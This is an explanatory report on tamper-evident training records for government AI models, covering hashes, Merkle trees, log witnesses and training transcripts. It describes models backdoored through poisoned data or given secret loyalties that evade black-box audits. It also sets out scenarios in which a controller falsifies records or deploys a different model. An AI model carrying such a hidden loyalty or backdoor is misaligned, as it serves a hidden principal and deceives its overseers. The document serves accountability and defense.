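# Tamper-evident records of how government AI models are trained

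## What a later reviewer of a state AI model would need to establish

People can alter a tamper-evident record, but anyone who checks it will find signs of the change. For an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the relevant record is its provenance, the documented history of the data, code, settings, people and earlier models that went into it. Such records are particularly useful when a government trains its own model or adapts a company's, because the officials in charge could build in behavior that serves themselves, and they usually hold the files too. Years later, a court, a legislature's auditors or the next government may want to know what happened, and they will be able to establish little of it by inspecting the finished model.

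### How training produces a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training begins with random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the computer draws a batch of documents from a huge collection, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and calculates for every weight which small change would have reduced the error. It makes those changes and draws the next batch. One such round is a training step. In its simplest form the step is

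w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, g(t) for the slope of the error on the current batch, and η for a small number that sets the size of the change. Most real training programs also carry running averages of earlier slopes from one step to the next. These averages are the optimizer state, and without them nobody can resume a run exactly where it stopped.

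Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the same training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model has no fixed text to imitate. It produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the computer changes the weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. The scoring rule therefore shapes much of what the model learns at this stage, as documents do in pretraining, and a record that listed only documents would omit it.

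During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and, where needed, the optimizer state at a given point. They do this mainly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Checkpoints are also the only direct record a reviewer has of what the model was like before it was finished.

Nobody can recover this history from the final weights. By the formula above, those weights equal the starting weights minus the sum of all the changes, and many different collections of documents, in different orders, could produce nearly the same weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contrasts this with ordinary software, where developers write explicit instructions and a security tool can flag a changed line. Poisoned data, meaning training examples that an attacker has slipped in, become part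 of the model's learned behavior and leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". An attacker needs few such examples. The study cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Querying a model does not make up for a missing training history. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained test models of three sizes to favor a particular actor under narrow conditions. It then tested black-box techniques, which rely only on queries, and gave auditors five levels of help. Detection improved once the auditors knew whom the model favored, but it stayed low overall. Monitoring the training dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples. A later reviewer can use that method only if somebody kept the dataset and the copy on file is the one used in training.

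### Which programs count

For training records, a government AI program is any arrangement in which a state body decides what goes into a model's training and controls the record of that training. Merely using a commercial model is not enough. Much of what the US military does with AI in 2026 is borderline, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it qualifies.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a "custom ChatGPT" for the platform in February. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, describes this version of ChatGPT as "tailored to warfighter needs",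 and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) refers to "government-tuned" models. A reviewer could not tell from these phrases whether anyone changed the models' weights. The official release lists chat, files and projects as the core of the product, so the tailoring may only be a choice of features.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each deal was worth up to $200 million. The contracts share language about future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Later versions added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

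One of the released documents also shows how hard it can be to establish which version of a document was in force when only the parties whose conduct is in question hold copies. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the document called for a special model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this was a draft and that the signed contract has no such clause. But the Freedom of Information Act request was for executed contracts only, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A clause about refusals is not evidence of a hidden objective.

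A plan made public in March 2026 would clearly count as a government program. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes how companies would train military versions of commercial models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Previously, models in classified settings could read such material but not learn from it. Training would take place in accredited data centers, and the Pentagon would own the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance, so the people best able to spot an odd training set would mostly be unable to look at it. The Pentagon intended to test first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

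The most extreme case is a single state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. Her proposals include a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models, an internal audit unit in addition to ordinary government oversight, and response plans for emergencies, including an internal power grab. In the wider debate over state control, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while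 the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any far-reaching government control.

Outsiders may have less information about these programs as they grow. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as it had under its old name.

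### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is behavior built into a model that appears only under a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a feature of the surroundings. The model otherwise behaves normally. A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that actor the principal, and its definition requires that the loyalty be undisclosed, so that operators, auditors and users do not know about it. A published instruction to favor the government's view would therefore be a loyalty but not a secret one. It might be objectionable, but the press and the public could argue about it.

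Sources use "secret loyalty" somewhat differently. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on someone's behalf across many situations without any trigger, and they judge that current models lack the awareness and agency to do this. The test models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* favored their principal only under specific conditions, so they were also backdoored. The two terms are easiest to distinguish if "backdoor" refers to how a behavior is triggered and "secret loyalty" to whom it serves. A model that ignores evidence against one official whenever it summarizes intelligence has a secret loyalty. If it does so only when a certain code word appears in the file, it also has a backdoor.

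### The executive as its own auditor

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, argues that the US executive branch has no incentive to look for hidden objectives that favor the executive. Every institution now positioned to evaluate the most advanced models is part of that branch, which classifies its evaluations, and no independent party audits the models for this kind of bias. The executive also has great power over the companies that build them. It buys their products, licenses the export of the chips they depend on, enforces antitrust law and decides which products agencies may purchase. It could influence a model without giving an improper order, because firms in regulated industries learn to anticipate what the regulator likes. The access that lets officials examine a model also gives them an opportunity to shape it.

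The government does have power over AI companies. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned its services from government use. A federal judge overturned that decision in August 2026, according to The Intercept, but a second case was still pending in September. By then, a senior Pentagon official told reporters, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. This was an open dispute over terms of use, so it supports only the premise that the government has leverage. The commentary's own precedent, the Biden White House's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts, is also an analogy. Two courts thought that pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court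 reversed them on standing without deciding the merits. The commentary cites no case in which an official had a loyalty planted in a model.

As the Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges, a government has every incentive to catch a model that favors its developer or a foreign state. Banerjee and Aarne have such threats in mind. They list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations as attackers, and they want teams from the intelligence agencies to test the security of AI infrastructure. A government that took this advice would probably have strong protection for its training runs and detailed logs of them. Many of these safeguards would work just as well against the government's own controller, meaning the official or group with authority over the program and its staff, including those who keep its records. However, logs held entirely by the controller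 can guard against a foreign spy but not against the controller.

The argument also treats the executive as one actor, but it rarely is, since agencies compete, staff object, and some disclose what they know. It may be fairer to say that leaders have little incentive to examine their own government's models while in power, but a new administration would have every reason to examine its predecessor's, and some reason to find fault with them whatever the facts. Good records would then also protect a controller who had acted honestly. The commentary makes a similar point about companies. If a company's models undergo outside evaluation, it can truthfully tell an official who wants a backdoor that the backdoor would not stay hidden.

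A company that trains a commercial model may refuse a government's demands, but a state that trains its own model employs the engineers. The conflict of interest is greatest in that case, which is why there are proposals for evaluators and record-keepers outside the executive.

### Five questions

A reviewer who receives a training record has to answer five questions before she can draw conclusions from it about the model that officials use.

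1. Is the record unaltered? She needs to know that the file is the same one that the program's staff wrote at the time.
2. Was it true when made? The staff may have written down one dataset and trained on another.
3. Is it complete? Every entry may be accurate while a whole stage of training has no entry.
4. Is the model in use the model recorded? The record describes one set of weights, and the government's servers may be running a different set.
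5. Does anything recorded produce hidden behavior? A full and honest list of ingredients still leaves open what the ingredients do together.

Each answer takes the reviewer one step from the file towards the model's conduct, so she needs all five answers. If she were 90 percent sure of each, and her doubts were independent, she would be only about 59 percent sure of all of them (0.9^5). In practice, her doubts will rarely be independent, since the same controller may be the source of several.

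Evidence for one link does little to establish the next. A hash, which is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file, can show that a list of documents has not changed since a certain date, but not that the list was accurate to begin with. Re-running part of the training can show that the recorded data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but someone could still have trained the model further after the last checkpoint. Matching the weights on the servers to the final recorded checkpoint shows which model is in use without showing how it is disposed to behave. These links are easy to confuse, and a controller could take advantage of this by saying that "the record is cryptographically secured", which sounds like an answer to all five questions but answers only the first.

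### A fictional program and five ways to abuse it

A hypothetical program illustrates the differences. A government trains a model of 1 trillion parameters on 2^30 documents, or about 1.07 billion. Training takes 100,000 steps, so each step uses about 10,700 documents if the run goes through the collection once. The staff save a checkpoint every 100 steps, which produces 1,000 checkpoints after the starting weights, with about 1.07 million documents between consecutive checkpoints. If 250 poisoned documents were enough here too, they would make up one document in 4.3 million, and most intervals between checkpoints would contain none. The experiment with 250 documents only tested models up to about one eightieth of this size, so the figure for a trillion parameters is a guess. Some years after the model enters service, an outside reviewer arrives. The controller, who heads the program, may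 have done any of five things.

In the first case, the controller has the records altered afterwards. The staff kept an honest list of the training data, which included material chosen to make the model favor the controller. When an inquiry looks likely, someone deletes those entries and edits the files to hide the gap. The wrongdoing is in the first link of the chain, and exposing it depends on whether anyone beyond the controller's reach holds an earlier fingerprint of the list.

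The second case is an omitted stage. The record contains no false entries, but it stops at step 100,000, and a small team then fine-tunes the model for a few hundred more steps without recording them. If the team had done this in the middle of the run, the controller would have found it harder to hide, because the next recorded checkpoint would no longer follow from the recorded data. The controller would have needed a false entry to cover the gap, so the second question would apply as well as the third.

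In the third case, the program's record is true and complete, but the controller has put a different model, with a different history, into service instead. Nothing is wrong with the recorded model, so the reviewer could study it for years without finding a problem.

In the fourth case, the staff log every document and every step, and the model on the servers is the recorded one. Each document in the harmful part of the data would pass inspection, but training on them together gives the model a disposition to serve the controller. The truthful answer to each of the first four questions is yes. The dataset monitoring that worked well in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* depended on samples that a monitor could recognize, and this controller deliberately avoids them.

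In the last case, the controller orders the record-keeping to stop, perhaps citing secrecy or an emergency. The existing records are accurate and unaltered, but they end at, say, step 60,000. Unlike in the second case, the reviewer can see that 40,000 steps are missing, but she cannot see what the program did during them. She also cannot tell from the gap whether a claimed emergency was real.

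## Tamper evidence through hashes, signatures and append-only logs

Only the first of the reviewer's five questions, whether anyone has altered the record, has a cryptographic answer that is well tested and takes few resources. Even that answer works only if someone outside the controller's reach obtains a few bytes from the program before the alteration.

A tamper-evident record can be altered, but anyone who checks it can detect the change. A tamper-proof record could not be altered at all. A record is authentic if it comes from the person or office named as its source, and true if the events it describes took place. If an official signed a false list of training data on the day of training and nobody changed it afterwards, the list would still be authentic and unaltered.

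Policy papers sometimes use these words less precisely. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, ask for "tamper-proof logging" in AI development. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop dishonest record-keepers from destroying or changing digital records they hold, so they settle for detection. They also point out that detection requires auditing, since even good mathematics can't reveal tampering in a log that nobody checks.

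### From a single hash to a tree

SHA-256, the most commonly used hash function, gives every file a 32-byte fingerprint, or hash, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In practice nobody can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, though this can change. Cox (2019) recounts in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* that the older function SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest controller could exploit such a break, because its staff write the files and could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash in advance. An archive meant to last for decades therefore needs fresh hashes under a newer function before the old one fails.

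A hash also works as a commitment. If the program gives an outsider the hash of its dataset today, it can't produce a different dataset in five years and pass it off as the original.

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to compute a short value that anyone can check with the public key but only the holder of the private key can produce. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, observe that developers rarely use signatures to bind their claims about a model's training to the model. They propose signed statements that include the hash of the exact weights file, so that nobody can attach one model's statements to another. In a state program, however, the controller's staff hold the private key and can sign a revised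 record as easily as the original. The signature is more useful to an outsider who has kept a copy of the signed record, because the program can hardly deny having signed it.

A training record has many entries, and their order matters. The simplest way to protect a sequence is a hash chain, in which each link covers the new entry and the link before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

Here H is the hash function, e(i) is entry number i, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. Changing one entry changes every later link. The controller could recompute them all, but the last link would then differ from the one an outsider had written down.

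Hash chains are awkward to check, because proving that one entry belongs to the chain means supplying something for every entry after it. With the fictional program's 2^30 documents, that comes to about 17 gigabytes of hashes on average. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four documents D1 to D4 the calculation is

root = H( H( H(D1) ‖ H(D2) ) ‖ H( H(D3) ‖ H(D4) ) )

Suppose a reviewer holds only the root and wants to know whether D3 was in the set. The program gives her D3, the hash of D4, and the combined hash of the first pair. She hashes D3, joins the result to the hash of D4 and hashes again, then joins that to the hash of the first pair and hashes once more. If the result matches the root, D3 was in the set, in third place. The two hashes she received are the inclusion proof.

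The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of documents adds only one level. For 2^30 documents, it takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's example of a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their prototype signed and logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009. At that speed, it could have logged every document in the fictional program in about a week.

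Inclusion proofs show that an item is present but not that one is absent, and a reviewer looking for planted data may care more about absence. To confirm that a suspicious document was never in the set, she needs either the whole list or a tree whose entries are sorted. With a sorted tree, the program can show her the two neighboring entries that the document would have fallen between.

### Logs that grow, and logs with two histories

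The record of a training run grows with every checkpoint, and each new entry produces a new root. The reader of an append-only log therefore needs a second kind of proof, which shows that the new root covers everything the old one did. *RFC 9162*, a specification for such logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The four old entries form the left half of the new tree, so the old root is now the hash at the top of that half, and the operator has to supply only the hash of the right half. If the old root and that hash combine into the new root, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first four entries.

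Less convenient sizes take more hashes (growth from three entries to seven takes four), but the number is at most the base-2 logarithm of the log's size, rounded up, plus one. For a log of the fictional program's 1,000 checkpoints, the limit is 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. These hashes make up a consistency proof, and a reader who asks for one at every visit can discard the old root each time.

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two logs. The controller's staff could give a court the root of a log that contains the embarrassing entries and give the legislature's auditors the root of one that omits them. Each log would only grow, so every proof would pass. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such inconsistent views defeat their audits, and that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

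Such a deception is hard to keep up. Cox explains that if a reader accepts only roots that extend the previous one, the operator must maintain the false version forever, and that two readers can expose it by comparing their roots once. If the operator signed both roots, the readers have proof of the deception.

Log witnesses routinely make the comparison. A witness keeps the latest root it has accepted and countersigns a newer one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. Readers trust a root only if at least N of a fixed pool of M witnesses have countersigned it. Two conflicting roots would need 2N countersignatures, and an honest witness signs only one of the roots, so at least 2N − M witnesses would have to be dishonest. If readers require seven out of ten, the controller would have to corrupt at least four.

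Witnesses do not judge what is in the log. Transparency.dev, a site for people who build these systems, gives the example of a firmware log whose witnesses could not tell whether an entry was legitimate firmware. This suits a secret program, because a witness handles only hashes and does not need to see classified data. But witnesses will also countersign a false entry as readily as a true one. The choice of witnesses depends on which institutions the controller cannot influence.

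Trusted timestamps are a simpler service. The program sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the date and time and signs the combination. Anyone can later confirm that the file existed by then. The file may be older than its timestamp, unless it contains something that nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices. A timestamp also doesn't rule out rival versions, since a controller could have two different dataset lists stamped on the same afternoon and produce the more convenient one years later. Witnesses who follow a single designated log would prevent this.

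### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested logs of this kind protect websites. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate in which a company or agency, called a certificate authority, confirms that a certain key belongs to that site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. That attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs in which anyone can look up the certificates authorities have issued.

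An authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry. Browsers check for these timestamps. Mozilla's Firefox requires two, from different operators, for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and three for longer ones. Site owners, or monitoring services they hire, search the logs for certificates the owners never requested. According to the newsletter Feisty Duck, five organizations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, and many logs contain more than two billion entries. That is about twice the size of the fictional dataset, so size is no obstacle to logging training documents.

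In the best-known case, in September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested, and traced it to internal testing at Symantec, which owned the issuing authority (Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the site owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google then found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 2,622, most of them for site names that had never been registered. The most encouraging part of this precedent for government records may be that outsiders could show that an organization's account of its own conduct was incomplete, because the organization was not the only one holding the evidence.

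Public logging worked less well in a later case. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority named Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website names, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs logs itself and offers its customers a monitoring service, but it learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and that the company had left some alerts off because there were too many to review. It calls the detection "a lucky one". Most programs that use the service do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept these out of the logs and they would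 still have worked in those programs.

Certificate logs depend for their completeness on browser makers, who can reject any certificate that isn't logged. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, describes Google's threat to do this as a game of chicken with the certificate authorities, which Google could win only once few sites still depended on unlogged certificates. The equivalent in a state AI program would be servers that refuse to run an unlogged model, but the state owns the servers and could disable that check. Site owners can also recognize a false certificate as soon as they see it, whereas few outsiders could tell that one training document among a billion should not be there.

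Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In four of those 16, the operator published inconsistent roots, which is also a sign of a dishonest log, but the known causes were ordinary mistakes: a key reused for a test log, a botched recovery, and a test log connected to the production database. Only one of the 23 failures came from a security compromise. In 2021, one flipped bit ruined a log called Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Web users noticed nothing because other logs were available. A government that keeps a single log has no other logs to fall back on, and a controller whose records fail to match a root could blame a similar accident. A mismatch proves that something changed, but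 showing that the change was deliberate requires independent copies or other evidence.

In 2023 the engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed serving logs as ready-made blocks of hashes. Let's Encrypt (2025), a large certificate authority, found this design much cheaper to run and more reliable. In the newer transparency logs that Valsorda describes, readers check an inclusion proof instead of relying on the operator's promise to add an entry. That would be the better model for training records, because Ayer's list includes six logs that accepted certificates and then failed to add them.

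### Publishing a root without revealing the data

A classified program could print its root in the official gazette every day. The root is 32 bytes long, and nobody can work backwards from it to the documents. But anyone who has an entry's hash can guess the entry and test the guess. If the entry is only the name of the agency that supplied a dataset, and there are 400 agencies, they can try all 400 in a fraction of a second.

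The remedy is a salt, a random value joined to the data before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ x)

Here x is the entry and r is a salt, for example of 32 bytes. To open the commitment later, the program reveals r and x, and the reviewer recalculates c. The commitment is binding because nobody can find another salt and entry that give the same c. It is also hiding, because a person who doesn't know r cannot test a guess about x. A plain hash is also binding, but it doesn't hide data that can be guessed.

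Every entry needs its own salt. Proving that one document is in the tree reveals the hash of a neighboring document, and without a salt, someone could guess that neighbor's contents and check the guess against the hash. Salts for 2^30 documents take up about 34 gigabytes, or the program can derive them all from one secret key. Whoever holds the salts can make an entry impossible to confirm by destroying its salt. The number and timing of the published roots may also reveal how busy the program is, but publishing on a fixed schedule hides most of that.

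*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applied commitments to training runs. After each pass through the data, the trainer combines its checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root to a shared ledger. A random draw then selects which stretches of the run will be checked, so the trainer cannot prepare those stretches specially. The trainer may delete the other checkpoints, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The largest model in the experiments had 500,000 parameters, one two-millionth of the fictional model's size. Deleting checkpoints would be a poor choice for a state program anyway, because a reviewer who arrived years later could not choose which stretches to check.

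### Write-once storage and audit devices

Hashes can show that files are missing but can't restore them, so the program also needs copies or storage that resists deletion. Write-once drives accept new data but don't let anyone overwrite it. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) lists their drawbacks for security logs. Someone has to replace each full drive by hand, and remote administrators can read a drive only through a computer that an attacker may already control, with no proof that the data they receive came from the drive.

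Speed is another difficulty. A busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries a second, and saving each one securely before work continues slows the machine badly. Most systems therefore save entries in batches, often tens of seconds apart. An attacker needs only a few hundred milliseconds to erase the traces, so they can be gone before the next batch is saved. Ahmad and colleagues built a separate device, attached by cable, that stores entries where the main computer cannot change them. The computer must wait for the device to store all earlier entries before any event that attackers typically use to take control, such as starting a new program. Other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The average slowdown across a range of ordinary programs was 6.3 percent.

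These results apply to a remote hacker who breaks into an honestly run machine. Ahmad and colleagues exclude physical attacks and disregard anything logged after the break-in. The method in Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) likewise protects only the entries made before an attacker captures the machine. The controller of a state program, by contrast, is in charge from the first day and has access to the building. The HARDLOG design also lets authorized administrators delete old logs to free up space. Crosby and Wallach make a more suitable assumption, that the log's operator is untrustworthy from the beginning. In a state program, write-once drives would be most useful against intruders, accidents and junior staff acting alone, and would constrain the controller only if somebody else had custody of them.

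### The fictional program with a log

Suppose the fictional program's 100,000 steps take 100 days, so the staff save ten checkpoints a day. They commit to the list of documents before training begins, log every checkpoint, and send the latest root to outside witnesses each night.

Under this arrangement the controller can no longer delete the harmful documents unnoticed. The reviewer asks for the complete dataset and recalculates its root, which will not match if anyone has deleted or edited a document. This takes a little over an hour if the documents average 4 kilobytes and her computer hashes a gigabyte a second. Sampling is unreliable because if 250 documents are missing and she requests a million at random, she has only about a 21 percent chance of requesting at least one of the missing ones.

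She cannot learn from a mismatch what the deleted documents contained. If a former employee kept copies along with their salts and inclusion proofs, she may still find out, because each proof would show that the document had been on the original list. The controller could also destroy the entire dataset. The reviewer would then have a root but nothing to compare it to, which would be suspicious, but she would learn little about the model.

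The protection starts only when the program sends a root to an outside party. If it sends one every night, the controller has less than a day to rewrite the latest entries. If it sends the first root after the run has ended, the controller can replace the whole history beforehand, build a new tree and have the witnesses countersign it, and every later proof would pass.

The log also would not expose a list that was false from the start. If the staff commit to one dataset and train on another, the witnesses will preserve the false list. The controller does lose some freedom by having to settle on one story before knowing what an inquiry will ask. The hashes alone will not reveal the lie, but someone may be able to catch it by testing the story against the checkpoints.

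A consistency proof covers only what somebody entered in the log, so it also can't reveal the unrecorded fine-tuning after step 100,000. Deciding what the program must enter is therefore as important as protecting the entries. The log's hashes also wouldn't reveal that the servers were running a different model, or that the training data was harmful even though each document looked innocent.

The nightly schedule helps most when the controller orders the record-keeping to stop at step 60,000. The witnesses would notice the missing root the next morning. They could then ask about any claimed emergency while the run was still going and the staff who knew what had happened still worked there.

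## What must be recorded, from datasets to the model in use

Before training starts, somebody has to decide what the staff must log. The core of a model's provenance is the training transcript, the full declared account of a run. It should let a reviewer repeat any part of the training and compare the result with the checkpoint on file.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes the transcript as

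T = {M, D, W}

where M holds the settings, the random seed and any other details needed to repeat the run, D the batches of training data in the order of use, and W the checkpoints, with optimizer state where the method needs it. Little of this is extra work. The method of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, asks developers only to fix the order of the data and the starting weights, and to store the random seeds. Developers of large models already save checkpoints.

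Without a rule for the starting weights, a government program could present its finished model as the random starting point and claim that no training had taken place. Shavit would require the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that anyone can reproduce them.

### The contents of a sufficient transcript

A sufficient record includes more than a reviewer would need to repeat a training run, such as who supplied the documents and who approved the model.

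| Entry | What it should hold |
|---|---|
| Source data | Supplier or web address, date of collection and hash of each document |
| Filters | Code and settings of each filter, with hashes of the data before and after |
| Batches | The exact documents in each training step, in order |
| Code and environment | Versions of the training code, libraries, drivers and compilers; type and arrangement of the chips |
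| Settings and seeds | Learning rate, batch size, error formula and all random seeds |
| Human feedback | Each rating, the instructions to the raters and the group they came from |
| Reinforcement learning | Code of the tasks and scoring rules, each attempt with its score, and a separate transcript for any model that does the scoring |
| Synthetic data | Hash of the model that wrote each sample, and the prompts it received |
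| Checkpoints | Weights and optimizer state |
| Approvals | Who approved each stage, on which tests and thresholds, and which candidates they rejected |

Filters are easy to overlook because each document they keep may look harmless. If a controller's filter removes all criticism of the controller, only a comparison with the unfiltered collection will reveal the bias. Other parts of the data-collection software can also act as filters. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that changing a routing rule in this software can alter a dataset while the sources and the training code stay the same.

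Reinforcement learning is harder to record because the model produces much of its own training material during training. Shavit proposes that a program commit to its data before training, but sees no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning. The program can still commit in advance to the tasks and scoring rules, and log the model's attempts as they occur. For synthetic data, the record needs to name the model that wrote it, because a model can pass on traits through text that looks harmless. That model then counts as a parent of the new one, so its own history is also relevant.

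Cesarano and Monperrus also count approvals as part of a model's history. If staff train five candidate models and a manager lowers a safety threshold so that the fourth passes, that decision affects which model the public gets, even though it doesn't change how any of them was trained.

The software entry would be too long to write by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. These depended on 11,508 further packages, and together they contained about 392 million lines of code. In practice, the program would run its training inside a packaged software environment, keep a copy of that environment and log its hash.

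### Signed statements and bills of materials

The entries also have to connect to each other and to the model. In-toto, a framework for securing software production, connects them with signed statements called attestations. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that each statement has one or more subjects, a type and a claim about the subjects. In the fictional program, the subject might be checkpoint 412, identified by its hash. The claim would be that the staff produced it from checkpoint 411 with the batches for steps 41,101 to 41,200 and a certain version of the code. The statement for checkpoint 411 would describe its own inputs in the same way, so a reviewer could follow the hashes backwards and notice any missing link.

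Sigstore, a widely used signing service, lets people sign without guarding a key for years. It ties a short-lived key to an identity the signer already has, such as a work account, and records the signature in a transparency log. A secret program would probably run a private copy of Sigstore. The controller's own computing department would then manage the accounts and could sign in an employee's name.

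An AI bill of materials lists a model's components in a standard format, such as CycloneDX or SPDX. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) gives a template that describes a program for predicting cancer risk. The model's entry includes a hash of the model but identifies its training data only by a name, a version and a serial number, so someone could change the data without changing the entry. Even if every component were hashed, a bill of materials would not describe the process that turned the components into a model.

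Some companies already sign the finished files routinely. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification that puts one signature over a list of hashes, which can cover weights, configuration files and datasets. At its release, fields for the sources of training data were only planned. The chip maker NVIDIA has used the specification since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its own catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company signs just before publication, so the signature is not evidence of how the models were trained.

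Tan and colleagues want to require such evidence before a model enters a trusted environment for training or use. In their design, a checkpoint called a promotion gate examines each model. The developer supplies in-toto statements about the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware, all bound to the hash of the weights, along with a bill of materials and security scan results. The gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. For example, it would quarantine a model that came from an unknown signer in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. Their position paper includes a plan for evaluation but no measurements, so it does not show how many attacks the gate would stop or how much work the quarantined models would cause.

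Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a working system, described in *AIBoMGen*. Developers upload a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run their own code on the machines. The platform trains the model in a fixed way, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials, so the developer never writes the record. Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, for training jobs that lasted between 13 and 231 seconds. Checks against the signed hashes reliably exposed files altered afterwards.

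These were small jobs on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, and the platform handles only classification and regression tasks. Larger files take longer to hash. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second would need 3 hours and 20 minutes for one 12-terabyte checkpoint of the fictional model, but the staff save a new one every 2 hours and 24 minutes. They would have to divide the hashing among several machines, which is easy because the checkpoint is already spread over many.

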